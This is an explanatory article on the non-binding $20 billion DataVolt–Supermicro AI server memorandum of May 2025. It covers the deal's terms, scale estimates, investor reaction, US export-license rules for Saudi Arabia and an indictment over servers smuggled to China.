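# The DataVolt–Supermicro $20 billion GPU server agreement of 2025

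## The two companies and the announcements of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, during President Donald Trump's visit to Riyadh, the Saudi data center developer DataVolt announced a multi-year, $20 billion agreement for the American manufacturer Supermicro to supply it with artificial intelligence servers. Three days later, Supermicro described the agreement as a non-binding memorandum of understanding, or signed statement of intent. The company gave no quantities, prices or delivery dates, which the two sides would have to settle in later contracts. Also on May 13, the White House announced that DataVolt planned to invest $20 billion in the United States, and some news coverage confused the two sums.

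### DataVolt and its owners

DataVolt develops and operates data centers and plans to run them largely on renewable power. Vision Invest, an investment holding company in Riyadh, founded it in 2023. Two wealthy Saudi families back Vision Invest through Abunayyan Holding and Al Muhaidib Group, according to Martin's *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (2026). Mohammed Abunayyan has led Vision Invest since it began in 2002, according to the Milken Institute's biographical page, *Mohammad Abunayyan*. The company invests in energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. It manages more than $95 billion of assets, according to a Standard Bank web biography of its chief executive, Omar Al-Midani, who also sits on DataVolt's board.

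Abunayyan is better known as the founder of ACWA Power, a Saudi company that builds power and desalination plants in a dozen countries. DataVolt drew its leadership from ACWA Power. *The Board of Directors*, part of ACWA Power's annual report for 2023, lists Abunayyan as chairman of two companies with "Data Volt" in their names, but Aguinaldo (2024), in *Saudi Arabia pivots to ESG-friendly tech*, named Paddy Padmanathan, a former chief executive of ACWA Power, as DataVolt's chairman. DataVolt may have changed chairmen between the two accounts, or they may refer to different legal entities.

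Rajit Nanda, DataVolt's chief executive from the start, spent nearly 15 years at ACWA Power and ran its finances and investments, according to the Milken Institute's *Rajit Nanda*. He helped the company borrow billions of dollars for projects around the world, and he told Martin that he intends to use that experience to fund DataVolt's expansion.

DataVolt had a short record when it announced the Supermicro deal. At its launch it had planned to invest an initial $5 billion in data centers across Saudi Arabia, Aguinaldo reported; the Supermicro servers alone would cost four times that. In May 2025 it was developing two data centers in Saudi Arabia and campuses in Bangladesh and Uzbekistan, according to Bisnow's *Saudi Firms Pledge More Than $20B In Data Center Projects Across U.S*. The Uzbek project gives an idea of the scale of DataVolt's actual financing. In June 2026 the company secured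 $150 million for a small data center in Tashkent, due to open late that year, according to CairoScene's *Saudi DataVolt Secures $150 Million for Uzbekistan Data Centre*. Its largest project by far is a campus at Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea coast. Mukaddam, Gray and Salter put the staff at about 175 in *DataVolt*, an interview with Nanda.

### Supermicro and what it sells

Supermicro (Super Micro Computer, Inc.) is a company in San Jose, California, that Charles Liang founded and still runs. It buys processors from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, builds them into computers of its own design and sells the finished machines. Supermicro's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report for the fiscal year that ended on June 30, 2025, describes how its engineers work with the chip makers while a new processor is still in development, so that a server for it can reach the market early. Speed matters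 because Supermicro has strong competitors, including Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta. Supermicro also has factories in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Malaysia, but it makes most of its systems in San Jose, a selling point in a deal that both sides presented as good for American industry.

The agreement covers GPU servers, which are computers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images. Training an AI model and running it to answer requests (inference) also consist mostly of simple arithmetic repeated on an enormous scale, and GPUs now do most of that work. Each server also contains ordinary processors, memory and network connections, which supply the GPUs with data.

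A large AI model needs many such servers working together. Supermicro therefore also sells rack-scale systems, which are cabinets of servers, networking and cooling that it assembles, tests and ships as one unit. The customer connects the cabinet to power, cooling and the network instead of installing each server separately.

Cooling is one reason to buy the whole cabinet. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, and fans struggle to remove it from a cabinet full of GPUs. In direct liquid cooling, liquid flows through a metal plate on top of each hot chip and carries the heat away. Pipes called manifolds divide the liquid among the servers, and a distribution unit pumps it and controls its temperature. Because the plumbing runs through the whole cabinet, somebody has to design the servers, the power supply and the cooling together. Supermicro claims that, in the best case,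 its latest version cuts electricity costs by 40 percent compared with air cooling.

Heat and electricity are also why the industry measures a data center by the electrical power it can use at one time, in megawatts (MW), rather than by floor space. Axios' *UAE, U.S. partnership to invest to power data centers* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, is enough for at least 700,000 American homes. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* describes a data center in Georgia with 28 MW for its computing equipment. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the site cost $1.1 billion and has the computing power of about 32,000 H100s, an earlier Nvidia GPU. At that cost per megawatt, $20 billion would correspond to roughly 500 MW. This is only an order-of-magnitude comparison, since chip prices change with each generation and a data center's cost normally includes the building. By comparison,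 the Tashkent data center will have 12 MW.

The sum was also very large for Supermicro. The company sold $22.0 billion of products and services in fiscal 2025, and $13.1 billion of that came from the United States, according to EdgarTools' *Note 4. Revenue*. At that rate, a $20 billion order would have exceeded two years of sales outside the United States. Supermicro reported sales of $39.1 billion for fiscal 2026, so the same order would now equal about half a year's sales.

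The announcement also came at a good moment for Supermicro. The company filed its overdue annual report for fiscal 2024, which ended in June of that year, on February 25, 2025. Supermicro (2025) announced that day that the report restated no earlier accounts and that the company again met Nasdaq's filing rules. On May 6, a week before the DataVolt news, Supermicro (2025) reported that quarterly sales had dropped to $4.60 billion from $5.68 billion in the previous quarter, and that profit had fallen by about two thirds. Liang explained that some customers had delayed decisions about which products to buy. The company cut its full-year sales forecast from at least $23.5 billion to between $21.8 billion and $22.6 billion. Such delays are costly because Supermicro depends on a few buyers. Four customers each accounted for a tenth or more of sales in fiscal 2025, up from one the year before.

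In 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to Fortune (2026), Supermicro told analysts that it was not named in the indictment and did not believe more employees were involved.

### The investment forum in Riyadh

DataVolt made its announcement on the day of the Saudi-US Investment Forum, the first stop on Trump's tour of the Gulf. The heads of Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Tesla attended, Goldman reported in *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* (2025), and Humain, a new AI company under Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced a $10 billion venture with AMD. Trump presented the deals together as a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States. *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025), a White House fact sheet from the same day, describes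 only some of the deals, and the sums it gives add up to about $283 billion. Half of that is Saudi Arabia's purchase of nearly $142 billion in American arms and military services, which is not an investment. Chiou (2025), in *Super Micro Computer signs $20bn deal with Saudi's DataVolt*, put the investment deals signed by the next day at $300 billion. Being announced that day was therefore weak evidence that a project had a contract or funding.

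### Three announcements and two sums of $20 billion

Three official statements from that week give a figure of $20 billion for DataVolt: the White House fact sheet, DataVolt's release, and the release in which Supermicro (2025) announced a "strategic partnership" on May 16. insideHPC's *Saudi Data Center Company DataVolt in $20B Deal with Supermicro* (2025) preserves DataVolt's release.

| | DataVolt, May 13, in insideHPC | White House, May 13 | Supermicro, May 16 |
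|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed multi-year partnership agreement | Plans with which DataVolt "is moving forward" | Non-binding memorandum, subject to definitive agreements |
| Location | Campuses in Saudi Arabia and the US | The US | "Initially" Saudi Arabia |
| What the $20 billion measures | The value of the deal | Investment in AI data centers and energy infrastructure | The estimated minimum market value of the products |
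| Business partner | Supermicro | None | DataVolt |

DataVolt and Supermicro were clearly describing the same arrangement. Liang supplied a quotation for DataVolt's release, so his company knew of the announcement on May 13. But the two accounts differ in more than legal status. DataVolt placed the campuses in both countries. Supermicro mentioned only Saudi Arabia, though the word "initially" left room for other places. Supermicro also dropped "multi-year" and gave no period. It went slightly further than DataVolt in treating $20 billion as a minimum, but that minimum applied to products the companies were contemplating, not to an order. Where the accounts conflict, Supermicro's deserves more weight because it is later and more specific, and comes from a listed company writing for its own investors.

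The White House figure is money that a Saudi company would spend on data centers and power supply in the United States, while the server figure is the value of goods that an American company would sell, at first for use in Saudi Arabia. In the fact sheet, officials listed gas turbines from GE Vernova and aircraft from Boeing as exports, but they did not include the servers in that list or mention Supermicro anywhere.

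The two sums could still overlap. Servers make up much of the cost of an AI data center, so a company that invested $20 billion in American data centers might well have to buy many of them, and DataVolt's release included US campuses. Bisnow called the server agreement a "separate" $20 billion deal and noted that it came hours after the White House announcement, but gave no other reason for calling it separate. Neither DataVolt nor the administration had disclosed the size or location of the American projects, which would be the company's first in the country. TradeArabia's *Saudi Arabia's DataVolt enters $20bn landmark deal with Supermicro* has a fuller text of DataVolt's release, which mentions "billion-dollar investments" in the United States but gives no total and does not connect them to the servers. Nanda came closest to linking the two when he said that the partnership would help DataVolt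 "accelerate our investment plans", but this is consistent with the sums being either overlapping or separate.

The fact sheet lists DataVolt a second time, with Google, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Uber, as one of six companies committing $80 billion to technology "in both countries". No source establishes whether the servers are part of that sum, the $20 billion, both or neither. There is therefore no basis for adding the two $20 billion figures into a $40 billion program, or for treating them as the same money. Their equal size and their publication within hours of each other at most suggest a connection.

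Reporters mostly ignored these distinctions, and the first to cover the deal had only DataVolt's account. On May 14 Chiou wrote that Supermicro had "inked" a $20 billion deal with a Saudi "data centre giant", though DataVolt was only two years old. Investors reacted at once. Supermicro's shares had gained 16 percent on the Tuesday of the forum, perhaps partly because a broker had raised its rating, and they surged again on Wednesday. Kawa (2025), in *Super Micro surges after reaching $20 billion partnership agreement*, noted that the deal was nearly as large as the company's market value of $23.3 billion.

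Supermicro's release of May 16 called the document non-binding, but some later coverage did not reflect this. Computer Weekly's *Trump visit bolsters Saudi AI* quotes Liang from the release but does not mention a memorandum. It also calls the purchase DataVolt's "$20bn investment in AI datacentre technology", which blurs the distinction between the server deal and the White House's investment figure. On May 20, the headline of MEED's *Saudi Arabia's DataVolt signs $20bn US chips deal* (2025) still presented the agreement as a signed deal.

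## What the memorandum commits each side to

Under the terms Supermicro made public, the memorandum does not oblige either company to do anything, so DataVolt does not have to buy any servers and Supermicro does not have to build them.

### The disclosed terms

The announcement is most concrete about the products. Supermicro planned to supply "ultra-dense GPU platforms" (servers that fit many GPUs into a small space), storage, networking, racks and liquid cooling, and to test everything together before delivery. That covers most of the equipment in a data center's computer rooms, but DataVolt would still need land, buildings and a power supply. The product list doesn't specify a chip or chip maker, and Supermicro builds servers with both Nvidia and AMD GPUs.

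Supermicro described the $20 billion as the "estimated minimum market value of the products contemplated in the transaction". DataVolt might pay less than market value, because large buyers negotiate discounts. David Weigand, Supermicro's chief financial officer, told analysts in November 2025 that the company prices a $10 billion order differently from a $1 billion order (*SMCI Q1 2026 Earnings Call*).

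Before any sale, the two sides would have to negotiate and complete "one or more definitive agreements", meaning binding contracts. That wording would allow them to proceed in stages, for instance by signing a contract for one building first and adding others if it went well. Supermicro gave no deadline.

Supermicro stated in the legal notice at the end of the release that the memorandum "is not binding". It also listed "will", "contemplate" and "estimate" among the words that mark a forward-looking statement, and warned that such statements do not guarantee future performance. Its earlier statement that it "will deliver" a complete system is therefore a forecast. Memoranda of this kind often include a few binding clauses, commonly on confidentiality or on negotiating only with each other, but Supermicro mentioned none.

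### What a purchase order would add

Supermicro did not give the quantities, prices, delivery dates or chip models, or say whether there was a deposit, whether DataVolt had agreed to buy only from Supermicro, or who would finance the purchase. A purchase order specifies the product, quantity, price and delivery date, and it binds both sides once the seller accepts it. The seller can then count it in its backlog, the total of accepted orders still to be delivered. The seller records revenue later, generally when the customer takes control of the goods. In May 2025 the DataVolt deal had reached none of these stages, and the servers would also need US export licenses.

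The missing payment terms matter because a server maker has to buy GPUs before it can sell them. In the quarter that ended in June 2025, Supermicro's gross margin (the share of sales left after the direct cost of its products) was 9.6 percent, according to *SMCI Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. At that margin, $20 billion of products would cost about $18 billion to make, and Supermicro ended the quarter with $5.2 billion in cash. It could have filled such an order only with deposits, a great deal of credit or a slow delivery schedule. Its later growth suggests how much cash large orders can require. In fiscal 2026, when sales nearly doubled, its operations used $6.8 billion in cash, and in June 2026 it raised $5.6 billion from investors, mainly to pay for work on new orders, according to *Q4 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

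On the same call, Weigand said that Supermicro tries to get purchase orders that customers cannot cancel. If a buyer cancels after a new generation of GPUs has appeared, the company may be left with outdated stock. DataVolt could withdraw from the memorandum at no disclosed cost. Even firm orders can be delayed. In the autumn of 2025, customers' last-minute configuration changes pushed about $1.5 billion of Supermicro's sales from one quarter to the next.

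### The US-made supply chain

In DataVolt's release, which AIwire (2025) reprinted, Nanda claimed that the partnership "guarantees us a U.S.-made supply chain for critical GPU systems". A non-binding memorandum cannot guarantee a supply chain, so the claim is wrong regardless of where the systems are made.

The weaker claim, that the servers would probably come from the United States, was plausible in May 2025 because Supermicro made so much in San Jose. But the company also had factories abroad, and no disclosed term reserved Californian production for DataVolt. Liang spoke about expanding manufacturing in the United States in DataVolt's release, but not in his quotation for Supermicro's release three days later.

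Supermicro has since expanded at home. By August 2026 it had announced a new 32-acre campus in Silicon Valley, which would bring its American premises to nearly 4 million square feet. It has also looked for sites closer to foreign customers, which Weigand expected to lower costs. In November 2025 Liang said that a production site in the Middle East would open "soon", and was still describing it that way in February 2026, in CRN's *Accelerating AI Boom Drives Supermicro to Record Q2 Revenue Growth*. Six months later, Liang's list of main facilities included none in the Middle East. If the plant opens, it would be an obvious supplier for a Saudi customer, and DataVolt's servers might then not be American-made. Even servers assembled in San Jose could contain chips that other companies had made abroad.

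### How much equipment $20 billion would buy

No quantities were disclosed, so the size of the deal has to be estimated. This estimate uses the GB300 NVL72, a cabinet that holds 72 GPUs and is built around the GB300, a processor from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Supermicro was selling this system in volume in 2026, although it had also begun shipping the successor, Vera Rubin.

In November 2025, Liang illustrated Supermicro's production capacity by multiplying 3,000 liquid-cooled racks a month by 12 months and by an example price of $3 million a rack. He was not quoting a price to a customer. At that price, $20 billion would buy about 6,700 racks containing 480,000 GPUs.

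The higher estimate is based on spending the full $20 billion on GPU racks, but DataVolt also wanted storage, networking and cooling equipment. If that equipment took a quarter of the money, the remaining $15 billion would buy 5,000 racks at $3 million each, which is the lower estimate. Spending the full $20 billion on racks at $4 million each would also buy 5,000.

Power is harder to estimate. In August 2026 Liang said that most of Supermicro's production lines for liquid-cooled racks could handle its densest models, at 250 kilowatts (kW) each. A GB300 rack should need less than that, so 250 kW is the upper limit, and the lower estimate assumes 125 kW.

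| | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on GPU racks | $15 billion | $20 billion |
| Racks, at $3 million each | 5,000 | about 6,700 |
| GPUs, at 72 per rack | 360,000 | 480,000 |
| Power per rack | 125 kW | 250 kW |
| Power for all racks | 625 MW | about 1,670 MW |

The power figures exclude the building's cooling plant and the other equipment. They are higher than the 500 MW suggested by the cost of the data center in Georgia, partly because that cost includes the building. The $20 billion would probably equip between 0.5 and a little over 1.5 gigawatts. Even the lower estimate is about 50 times the capacity of the data center DataVolt is building in Tashkent.

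At Liang's target of 3,000 liquid-cooled racks a month, Supermicro could produce everything in the deal in a little over two months, so its factories would not have been the main obstacle.

### The response of investors

Investors reacted to the announcement before they knew that the agreement was non-binding. Supermicro's shares rose nearly 18 percent in premarket trading on May 14, according to TipRanks' *Super Micro jumps after reaching 20b partnership agreement with DataVolt*. That is a gain of about $4 billion, based on the $23.3 billion market value that Kawa gave.

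The deal alone could hardly have justified the rise in Supermicro's shares. The company's operating margin, the share of sales left after production and running costs, was 5.3 percent in the June 2025 quarter, excluding stock-based pay. At that rate, $20 billion of sales would bring in about $1.1 billion of operating profit. Supermicro gave no period for the deal, but if it were spread over five years, it would bring in $4 billion of sales and roughly $210 million of operating profit a year. The total value of the shares had risen by about four times the $1.1 billion, which is a figure before tax and makes no allowance for the chance that the deal would fall through.

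Investors may have had other reasons to buy. A week earlier, Supermicro had blamed weak sales on customers delaying decisions, and a huge new customer suggested that the delays were ending. Investors may also have expected repeat orders, or been caught up in the excitement over Gulf spending on AI. Margins later improved, and the operating margin was 10.9 percent in the September 2026 quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Super Micro Computer Inc Earnings*. At that rate the deal would earn about $2.2 billion in operating profit. However, Liang acknowledged in August 2026 that very large GPU orders usually have lower margins than the company's average.

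### The deal in Supermicro's later reports

On Supermicro's August 5, 2025 earnings call, the first after its fiscal year closed, Ruplu Bhattacharya of Bank of America asked how quickly a memorandum announced that quarter would turn into business, and at what profit margin. The transcript garbles the customer's name, but the description fits DataVolt. Bhattacharya counted it among "sovereign" customers, the industry's term for governments and government-backed companies that build their own AI infrastructure. The term applies only loosely to DataVolt, because private Saudi families own the company.

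Liang answered that many countries needed AI infrastructure and liked Supermicro's complete data center packages. Weigand added that the company did not yet have enough experience with sovereign customers to forecast margins. Neither gave a date or an amount. Later in the call, Vijay Rakesh of Mizuho asked how much of the forecast of at least $33 billion in fiscal 2026 sales came from a recently announced win, again apparently DataVolt. Liang declined to discuss a specific customer but said he expected the Middle East to become a good share of the company's business.

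Neither executive mentioned a definitive agreement then, though it would have been a natural time to do so if one existed. Nobody mentioned DataVolt or Saudi Arabia on the calls of November 2025 or August 2026. AlphaSense's summary of the November 2026 call does not name DataVolt either, though a summary could easily omit a passing remark.

Supermicro's silence is weak evidence by itself. Weigand told analysts that the company does not usually discuss individual customers or its backlog, and in August 2026 it reported more than $60 billion of new orders from a single quarter without naming the buyers. An order from DataVolt could be among them. However, Liang talked freely about Elon Musk's company xAI when an analyst brought it up. Supermicro had also already named DataVolt as a customer in a press release, so confirming a contract would have revealed little.

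In November 2025, six months after the memorandum, Liang reported more than $13 billion of outstanding orders for GB300 products, including the largest deal in Supermicro's 32-year history. A binding $20 billion order for those products would have exceeded that total, so DataVolt had almost certainly not ordered the full amount of Nvidia's then-current systems, though it might have placed a smaller order.

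Sales by region offer another test. Supermicro appears to assign sales to the place where the servers go, since Weigand attributed a jump in Asian sales to an American customer that had opened a data center there. Deliveries to Saudi Arabia should therefore count as sales outside the United States. The company does not report Saudi sales separately on its calls, but they cannot exceed the regional totals. The table combines regional percentages from the calls and AlphaSense with quarterly sales, including the $11.1 billion that Supermicro reported for the June 2026 quarter and the $19.9 billion that secwatch.observer's *Supermicro Q1 FY27 net sales $19.9B vs $5.0B a year ago* (2026) gives for the September 2026 quarter.

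| Quarter ending | Total sales | US share | Sales outside the US | Of which outside Asia and Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $5.8 billion | 38% | $3.6 billion | $0.3 billion |
| September 2025 | $5.0 billion | 37% | $3.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $11.1 billion | 71% | $3.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| September 2026 | $19.9 billion | 80% | $4.0 billion | $0.6 billion |

Supermicro's quarterly sales almost quadrupled between September 2025 and September 2026, and nearly all of the growth came from the United States. In the September 2026 quarter, the company sold about as much as the memorandum contemplated in total, but its sales outside the United States were only slightly higher than when it signed. A rapid Saudi rollout would have raised those sales much more.

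Slow deliveries might not be visible in Supermicro's regional sales figures. Spread evenly over five years, the deal would add $1 billion a quarter. Sales outside the United States, Asia and Europe reached about that level in the first half of 2026, but Supermicro has not linked the increase to DataVolt or Saudi Arabia, and the figure fell by almost half in the next quarter. The release that insideHPC published also included servers for DataVolt's planned American campuses. Those would not be identifiable in the regional figures either, because Supermicro would presumably count them as US sales.

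## The US export licenses the servers need

Supermicro would need a US export license to ship the servers to Saudi Arabia. An export license is government permission to send a controlled product to a named buyer in a named country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants these licenses and enforces the rules. No license for DataVolt is publicly known. In November 2025, the department announced a large Saudi approval, but it was for Humain and covered only a small part of what $20 billion would buy.

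### How a server reaches a Saudi buyer

The exporter first works out which controls apply to the product. Powerful AI chips have the code 3A090 and computers that contain them have the code 4A090, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rules by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Related codes cover similar products that the government also controls for another reason, such as encryption. Servers with GB300s fall within these controls.

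Supermicro servers built in Taiwan, in Malaysia or at the Middle Eastern plant that Liang has promised would also need a US license, because the rules cover foreign-made products that depend on American technology. BIS kept that worldwide reach when it revised the rules in November 2026.

Whether an export needs a license depends on the destination as well as the product. BIS groups countries by the risks it sees in them and places Saudi Arabia in group D:4, which concerns missile technology. In October 2022, BIS aimed its first controls on AI chips at China. A year later it added products and countries, partly to close loopholes, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. Since those changes took effect on November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send these chips and servers to any buyer in Saudi Arabia.

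Supermicro, as the exporter, would normally apply for the licenses. It would have to state the product, quantity and value, who would receive and use the servers, and for what purpose. The memorandum left most of this open, so the two companies would have to agree on a fairly detailed order first. BIS can consult the State, Defense and Energy departments. Reviewers want to know whether the buyer is genuine, who controls it and whether the chips could end up with someone else.

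The talks over Humain's chips give some idea of what a large Saudi application involves. Negotiators discussed where the chips would be stored, who would have access and which network they would join, according to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*. Humain submitted an operating plan for its sites. The Americans wanted to limit the chips to uses approved in advance and to keep Chinese equipment out of the data centers. The Saudis accepted safeguards but rejected any arrangement they thought would compromise their technological sovereignty.

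BIS can make such demands conditions of the license. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, expected Saudi licenses to ban Chinese technology and personnel, and to require activity logs, audits and a right of inspection for US officials. BIS also has a program that lets data center operators it has vetted in advance receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. In October 2025, not even Humain was on the list of vetted operators.

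The controls continue after delivery. They cover reexports, which are shipments onward to another country, and transfers to a new user or use within the same country. DataVolt might need permission again to pass its servers to another Saudi company.

Servers installed in the United States need no export license because they don't leave the country. Supermicro could ship racks from San Jose to the US campuses in DataVolt's original announcement as an ordinary domestic sale, even though DataVolt's owners are Saudi. DataVolt would need a license only if it later moved the servers abroad.

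### The changes of rule since January 2025

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days in office. The rule would have extended the license requirement to the whole world and divided countries into tiers. Saudi Arabia was in the middle tier, which limited each country to roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, with some exceptions. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of the changes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

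They never had to, because BIS announced in the same week as the Riyadh forum that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. This removed a limit that DataVolt's deal with Supermicro would have exceeded many times over. The servers still needed an export license, because the 2023 rules already required one for shipments to Saudi Arabia.

The administration then dealt with the Gulf states one by one. Martin reported that the US and Saudi governments signed an AI partnership in November 2025 without announcing its details or how many chips the kingdom could buy. On November 19 the Commerce Department authorized Humain and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. Bloomberg's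 *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) describes the limit as an amount of computing power, which suggests that Humain could choose other chip models.

Humain's approval for 35,000 chips equals 7 to 10 percent of the estimated 360,000 to 480,000 GPUs that DataVolt's $20 billion would buy. Humain's chips would fill about 490 racks and cost about $1.5 billion at the rack price used in that estimate. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module containing two GPUs, so the share would be 15 to 19 percent if the Commerce Department was counting modules. In either case, DataVolt would need a far larger approval than Humain's to have everything in the memorandum delivered to Saudi Arabia.

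In July 2026, BIS allowed the Emirates' government and approved companies there, including G42, to receive advanced chips without a license, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The exemption also covered American companies operating in the country, such as Amazon and xAI. BIS cited the Emirates' help against Iran and their investment in the United States. The change did not extend to Saudi Arabia.

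The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster reads it as also restoring the earlier license requirement for group D:4, which should end any doubt about Saudi Arabia's position. The bureau added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere.

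The new rules are mainly meant to control remote access. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to any business whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. BIS will decide case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

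BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 has a score of about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The Georgia data center used earlier for comparison has more than 40 times as much computing power as the threshold. A large Saudi campus could therefore reach it by serving a single mid-sized Chinese customer.

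This matters to DataVolt because Nanda told Martin that the company would sell all 1.5 GW of its planned NEOM capacity to customers abroad. DataVolt would have to find out who ultimately owns those customers and keep checking, because a data center that takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips arrive needs a license at that point.

### DataVolt's access to chips

Nanda told Martin in September 2026, "We do not anticipate any challenges getting the chips we need," but he would not discuss the terms of the US–Saudi agreement. He also promised that DataVolt's infrastructure would contain no Chinese components or technology. That should help DataVolt get a license, since American negotiators demanded the same of Humain, but it does not address the November rules, which concern DataVolt's customers rather than its suppliers.

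The lack of a publicly known license is only weak evidence that DataVolt doesn't have one. US law generally keeps license applications confidential, and the administration had diplomatic reasons to publicize Humain's approval. Nanda's confidence might rest on private assurances or an unannounced license, or it might be the ordinary optimism of a chief executive who was still trying to secure financing.

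Alternatively, DataVolt may rely on Humain, its partner at Oxagon since August 2026. This is a reasonable inference, but neither Martin's account of the partnership nor TradeArabia's *HUMAIN, DataVolt to develop 100MW of NEOM AI Data Center* (2026) mentions such an arrangement. It would depend partly on the license. If Humain kept ownership of the servers and DataVolt only housed them, BIS might need to approve little more than the new location. A sale to DataVolt would be a transfer to a new user.

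There may not be enough chips to share in any case. In a January 2026 Middle East Institute memo, Mohammed Soliman estimated that a gigawatt of capacity requires roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, the partners' first 100 MW would take about 50,000, more than Humain's entire 2025 approval. Humain also has other data centers to fill. It has since expanded its plans with Nvidia by 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That would take about 42,000 more chips. Humain probably needs further approvals, unless it already has unpublished ones.

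Turmoil at Nvidia could also complicate both Gulf states' data center plans, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*.

### The dispute over chip sales to the Gulf

Supporters and critics of these sales both want to keep the most advanced chips away from China. They disagree about how hard that is and what the United States gets in return for the risk.

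In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, argued that smuggling was easy to prevent because AI supercomputers weigh two tons and an auditor could visit a data center and count the racks. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) also called the worry about smuggling overplayed, mainly because American companies or their close partners would run or rent most of the computing power. That argument fits a campus owned by DataVolt less well than it fits the Emirates, where American companies were expected to get four-fifths of the chips.

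An essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk that month harshly criticized counting racks. Somebody could replace the GPUs with dummies, and BIS has few people to check. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter, recalled a former senior BIS official saying in 2022 that the department had only two people in China for site visits.

The criminal case involving Supermicro has since given the critics some support. According to the indictment described in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a contractor helped stage dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. An inspector who only counted machines could have missed the deception. Inspections may still be useful, but they have to establish that the machines are real and working.

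Tracking software could help. Nvidia plans to require cloud companies outside the United States to verify the location of their GPUs, but has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Saudi Arabia from China but not to detect that a rack has moved to a nearby warehouse. Patel and colleagues had also warned that anyone with physical access to a GPU could fake its location, so they wanted inspections as well.

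The ChinaTalk essay described remote use as a bigger danger than smuggling. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Saudi Arabia without moving anything, and no inspection of the hardware would reveal it. Patel and colleagues proposed identity checks on anyone renting more than a set amount of computing power, but admitted that intermediaries had got around similar checks in the chip industry. The November 2026 rules take much the same approach and have the same weakness. The license requirement depends on what the exporter or data center knows, so a customer that hides its Chinese owner well enough could still evade it.

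The benefit to the United States is harder to judge. Patel and colleagues argued that the sales would tie the Gulf to American hardware and software before China could compete, since Huawei could not yet make enough AI chips to export many. The ChinaTalk essay argued that if China has no chips to spare, the United States risks little by waiting. It also argued that buying American chips may not tie customers to other American products, because developers can often switch AI models by changing a few lines of code. Chavez argues against waiting because China's chip and cloud industries are advancing quickly and the opportunity may not last.

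The Gulf also offers money and electricity. The ChinaTalk essay acknowledged that the electricity was a real benefit, since data centers in the United States are short of power. It gave less weight to the money because the big American technology companies could already afford all the available chips, so every GPU sent to the Gulf would leave one fewer for them. Supermicro's recent growth came almost entirely from American sales, so it had little need for Gulf customers.

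In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for exports of certain chips to China with case-by-case review. This weakens the objection to selling the same chips to Saudi Arabia, but not the objection to selling more powerful ones.

For a company like DataVolt, the license conditions matter more than the general argument over the sales, but outsiders cannot assess those conditions. Soliman favors the sales but wants the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements so that companies know what to build. Chavez also broadly favors them, but warns that without effective oversight the Gulf's AI systems could be American "in name only".

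### The criminal case and Supermicro's own risk

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people then associated with Supermicro, the company that would apply for DataVolt's licenses (Supermicro, 2026). Prosecutors allege that from about October 2023 the three conspired to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China without licenses. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the contractor accused of staging the dummy servers.

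Supermicro is not a defendant. Liaw resigned from the board the day after the announcement, and the company dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two. On April 7, Supermicro confirmed that its independent directors were investigating. It has said the case has not affected its operations.

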